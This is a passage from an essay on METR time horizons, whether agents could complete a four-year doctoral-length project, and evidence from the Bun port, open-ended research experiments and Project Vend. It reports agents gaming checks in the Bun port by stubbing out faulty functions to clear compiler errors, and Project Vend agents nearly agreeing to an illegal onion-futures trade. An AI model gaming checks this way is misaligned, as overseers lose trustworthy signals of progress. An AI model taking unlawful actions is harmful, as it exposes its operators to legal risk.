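$$p = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $t$ is the task's length, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The same curve gives an 80% horizon, which is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the horizon as a measure of difficulty. A horizon of 16 hours doesn't mean that an agent works alone for 16 hours, since agents are usually several times faster than people. An agent's chance of success also varies among tasks of that length, rather than being 50% on each. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at 2 hours 17 minutes, the agent always succeeded on about a third of the tasks close to that length, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

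METR also counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into shorter ones, so a thousand one-hour maths problems count as one-hour tasks. A typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier problems.

### Sixteen hours, and why longer values are unreliable

In May 2026, METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, with an interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

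The set had too few long tasks. Of its 228 tasks, 31 took people eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest, according to its January 2026 update. In a March 2026 analysis, METR found that about 80% of its estimates were within a factor of four of the true length, and that no task took more than 30 hours.

Because there is so little data on the longest tasks, small choices in the analysis can change the estimated horizon substantially. The March analysis puts the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours. Excluding the tasks that METR has made public lowers the estimate to just over 7 hours. If the analysis instead keeps those tasks but counts every attempt at a task shorter than 15 minutes as a success, the estimate falls to 9 hours, even though this change can only improve the agent's record. The estimate falls because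 careless failures on easy tasks had flattened the fitted curve and pushed its midpoint towards longer tasks.

The 80% horizon is much shorter. For Opus 4.6 it was just over an hour, or a little over two hours after the same change to the short tasks. So an agent with a 12-hour horizon could still fail about one in five tasks that take a person an hour. According to METR's January 2026 note on the measure's limits, some work needs a success rate of 98% or more before it is worth automating.

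METR has since added harder tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's November results. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and some depend on judgement. Some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but the models did worse on judgement than on coding. In one task, the models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful. The 16-hour figure comes from the older tasks and is best read as a minimum for May 2026.

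### The distance to a four-year programme

METR counts 167 working hours in a month, which makes about 8,000 in four years. (The doctoral agent's 44,160 ten-minute steps come to 7,360 hours, a difference of about a tenth of a doubling.) The distance from 16 hours is

$$\log_2 \frac{8000}{16} = \log_2 500 \approx 9 \text{ doublings}.$$

How long nine doublings would take depends on the rate.

| Doubling time | Where the rate comes from | Time for nine doublings |
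|---|---|---|
| 89 days | METR, models since 2024 | 2.2 years |
| 4 months | Newsroom America | 3.0 years |
| 131 days | METR, models since 2023 | 3.2 years |
| 196 days | METR, models since 2019 | 4.8 years |

An agent that reached 8,000 hours on this measure would still fail half the time on tasks of that length. To reach 8,000 hours with an 80% chance of success, Opus 4.6's horizon would have to double about 13 times, which would take 3.2 years at the fastest of these rates and 7.0 years at the slowest. If newer agents already have longer horizons, fewer doublings remain.

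There are good reasons not to treat this arithmetic as a forecast. The curve has no data beyond 30 hours, and extending the Opus 4.6 curve to 8,000 hours gives the model roughly a 2% chance of completing a four-year project today, which is hard to believe.

Some doublings of the time horizon are also harder than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data and found that tasks taking people from 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from 3 to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Several doublings in the historical trend came from that easy stretch. There could be another easy stretch, or a very hard one, between 30 and 8,000 hours.

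METR's tasks are self-contained and a program can score them, while most projects that take months involve other people. METR calls speculation about horizons of months or years "fraught" because, for example, it is unclear whether an agent with a three-year horizon would need as much feedback from a manager as a person does, or none at all. METR had no tasks with repeated human interaction, so its data couldn't answer this. It also found that agents did substantially worse when people judged their work as a whole, as examiners judge a thesis, than when a program scored it.

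Time horizons also depend on the kind of task. METR found that they were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required using a computer by sight, a difference of five to seven doublings. It put Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam goes further and argues that the charts badly mislead people about current abilities. He cites data from OpenAI and Google on their own staff's use of AI, in which agents complete much shorter tasks than the charts suggest. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80% success rate also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend would predict. This is a serious objection to using the nine doublings as a timetable for real work. However, growth could speed up. One published forecasting model puts the first fully automated programmer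 anywhere from 2028 to 2050, depending only on whether it assumes that later doublings get easier.

### Half a million lines in eleven days

Actual projects are clearer evidence of what long work requires. The largest is the port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how agents translated its 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days in May 2026. Sumner thinks three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year. That is roughly 6,000 working hours in total, or three-quarters of a four-year programme.

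Jarred Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. He has an interest in the result because the agents mostly used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. But the port clearly works, and Anthropic has used it in its own coding tool since June.

Sumner's goal of rewriting Bun fits into a sentence, but he also planned the work and supervised the agents. He spent about three hours with Claude working out how to translate common patterns, and had agents write a guide to how long each piece of data should stay in memory. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. Up to about 64 copies of Claude worked at once. For most of the 11 days, he read their output and changed their instructions when something went wrong. At Anthropic's public prices, the computation would have cost about $165,000.

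The agents also got constant feedback. Two other copies of Claude looked for faults in each piece of code. The compiler, which turns code into a working program, produced a list of about 16,000 errors to fix. Bun's existing tests then made over a million checks on each of the main operating systems. At one point the agents removed compiler errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty ones, much as the Minecraft agents had exploited their reward programs. Sumner told the reviewers to reject workarounds that needed long explanations, and the problem stopped within a few hours.

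The first stage of the port shows what would have happened with less feedback. Sumner had forbidden the agents to run the compiler while they translated the files, because it was slow and they were getting in each other's way. After they had written, reviewed and corrected all the code, in Sumner's words, "Absolutely none of it worked yet." The 16,000 errors amount to about one for every 33 lines of the original. The agents had predicted fairly well what would compile, but even a low error rate produces many errors over half a million lines. A single pass-or-fail grade at that stage would have been a fail, and it would not have shown where the errors were.

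After every test had passed, people still found 19 places where the new version had broken something. Most involved code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. For example, Rust leaves certain debugging checks out of the final program, along with any useful code that a programmer has put inside them. Neither the agents nor the reviewers had predicted the consequences of these differences.

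The agents could translate most files separately, so by METR's definition the first stage was more like 1,448 short tasks than one long one. Getting the tests to pass was more like a long task, because fixing one part can break another.

### Two unpublished research questions

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on work closer to a doctorate, where the student has no earlier version of the thesis to translate. The agents were given the main questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but weren't yet public. One paper was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when new data differs too much from the data a model has learned from.

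An agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each question for six days, with web access, specialized processors for experiments, and $3,000 to spend on the model. The original authors then graded the resulting papers as they would any submission. On a scale from 1 to 6, one paper got a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, fixed broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nearly all the project's collaborators had expected them to get stuck in a loop of errors. People intervened only to fix a bug in the scaffold, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing.

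Most of the failures were errors of judgement. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, based on small tests, and finished with more than half of their model budget unspent. They also ignored a nine-page limit, which would have disqualified both papers automatically.

The agents got feedback on each draft from a separate AI reviewer, which never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds. It also raised many of the objections that the human experts made later, such as the use of hand-picked examples. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats.

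In reinforcement learning terms, the agents had a reasonable estimate of the value of their situation, since they could tell that the paper would probably be rejected. They seemed not to know which action would improve it. This could be a gap in their world model, or they may have been able to predict that a new research design would help and still preferred to polish the old one. Kirgis and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether the cause was a lack of creativity, poor judgement or a tendency to commit too early.

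There were only two papers, and the graders knew that an AI had written them. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different scaffold had similar results, but stronger models have appeared since. Other AI-written papers have passed blind review at a workshop and at a major conference, but Kirgis and colleagues give these acceptances little weight because a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes. Their experiment is still the best available evidence on whether an agent can do the central part of a doctorate, and its results for mid-2026 models are discouraging.

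### The research intern

AI companies give their agents shorter research tasks. OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (September 2026) that it had an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Agents still needed a lot of supervision on the tasks they completed successfully. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. At that rate, an 8,000-hour programme split into eight-hour tasks would involve more than 500 interventions. By comparison, a student who met a supervisor weekly for four years would have about 200 meetings. This is a rough comparison, because an intervention could be anything from a brief clarification to a rescue.

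OpenAI's researchers also set the priorities and decide which results to pursue, and agents do very little of the high-level planning. This is reasonable for an "intern", but the doctoral agent would have to choose its own tasks for four years, and the agents in the NeurIPS experiment failed by choosing badly.

Anthropic seems to work similarly. METR spent August to October 2026 inside the company and concluded that it was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. But according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), staff told METR that AI mainly assists their research and rarely contributes with full autonomy, although there are signs this will change soon.

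### A shop in an office

In Project Vend, a less technical example of long work, Anthropic let Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office for about a month in 2025. The agent's instructions, quoted in Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), were to "generate profits" by stocking popular products. The agent could search the web, keep notes, set prices and message its customers. People from Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, restocked the fridge.

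The agent lost money despite plenty of feedback from its bank balance and from customers who told it what it was doing wrong. It sold tungsten cubes for less than it had paid for them, and offered a staff discount although nearly all its customers were staff. When an employee pointed this out, the agent announced that it would end its discount codes, then brought them back within days. More frequent feedback wouldn't have helped much, because the agent didn't reliably act on the feedback it had.

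By December the shop was making a profit in most weeks. Anthropic's report on the second phase describes newer models, better tools for research and stock-keeping, and a second agent that acted as chief executive and set sales targets. The chief executive probably did not cause the improvement. It reduced discounts by about 80% but tripled the number of refunds, and it sometimes exchanged messages with the shopkeeper through the night about "eternal transcendence".

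Anthropic thinks one of the most useful changes was making the agent follow procedures, such as checking costs and delivery times before quoting a price. If so, the agent did better largely because it looked things up instead of guessing, as Brooks would have recommended. But the model and many other things changed between the two phases, so we can't tell how much each contributed. The agents still needed what Anthropic calls "a great deal of human support", partly to move goods and partly to get the agents out of trouble. In one case an employee had to stop them from agreeing to trade onion futures, which are illegal in the United States.

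### Where the frequent feedback comes from

Sumner gave the agents porting Bun a goal, and they achieved it 11 days later. At almost every step they got feedback on whether they were on the right track, so the port doesn't show that agents can pursue a distant goal with sparse rewards. Much of that feedback came from earlier human work. Sumner began writing Bun in 2021, and by 2026 the old program defined the correct behaviour of the new one in nearly every situation, and thousands of test files could check it.

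An original thesis has nothing comparable to check it against, but a doctoral agent could still create some feedback, for example by testing its analysis on data with known answers or asking another agent to criticize a chapter. This should work well for the engineering, but the NeurIPS experiment suggests that it wouldn't yet be enough for choosing a topic.

Human students also get feedback before they finish a project. A supervisor who reads their drafts provides much of the feedback that the compiler and tests provided in the Bun port, though more slowly and less reliably. A fair test of an agent would therefore allow it a supervisor and count how often it needed one. To test whether agents can work without intermediate feedback, someone could repeat a port like Bun's and let the agents run the compiler and tests only once, at the end.

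None of the accounts of these projects describes a separately trained world model. Agents built from language models, tools and notes can therefore complete work that would take people thousands of hours without one, at least when they get quick feedback on their mistakes from the environment. Like VPT's success in obtaining diamonds in Minecraft, this suggests that an explicit world model isn't strictly necessary, though the language models had evidently learned to predict a great deal about code.

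None of these agents has completed a programme lasting several years when given only a one-sentence goal. OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher, which would still work under human supervision, is March 2028. One reason there is no example yet is that too little time has passed. Agents can do a year of programming in 11 days, but they can't speed up a supervisor's reading or bring forward an annual review. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, its 50% time horizon was about three and a half minutes, and an agent that started a four-year doctorate that day would not have finished by November 2026.
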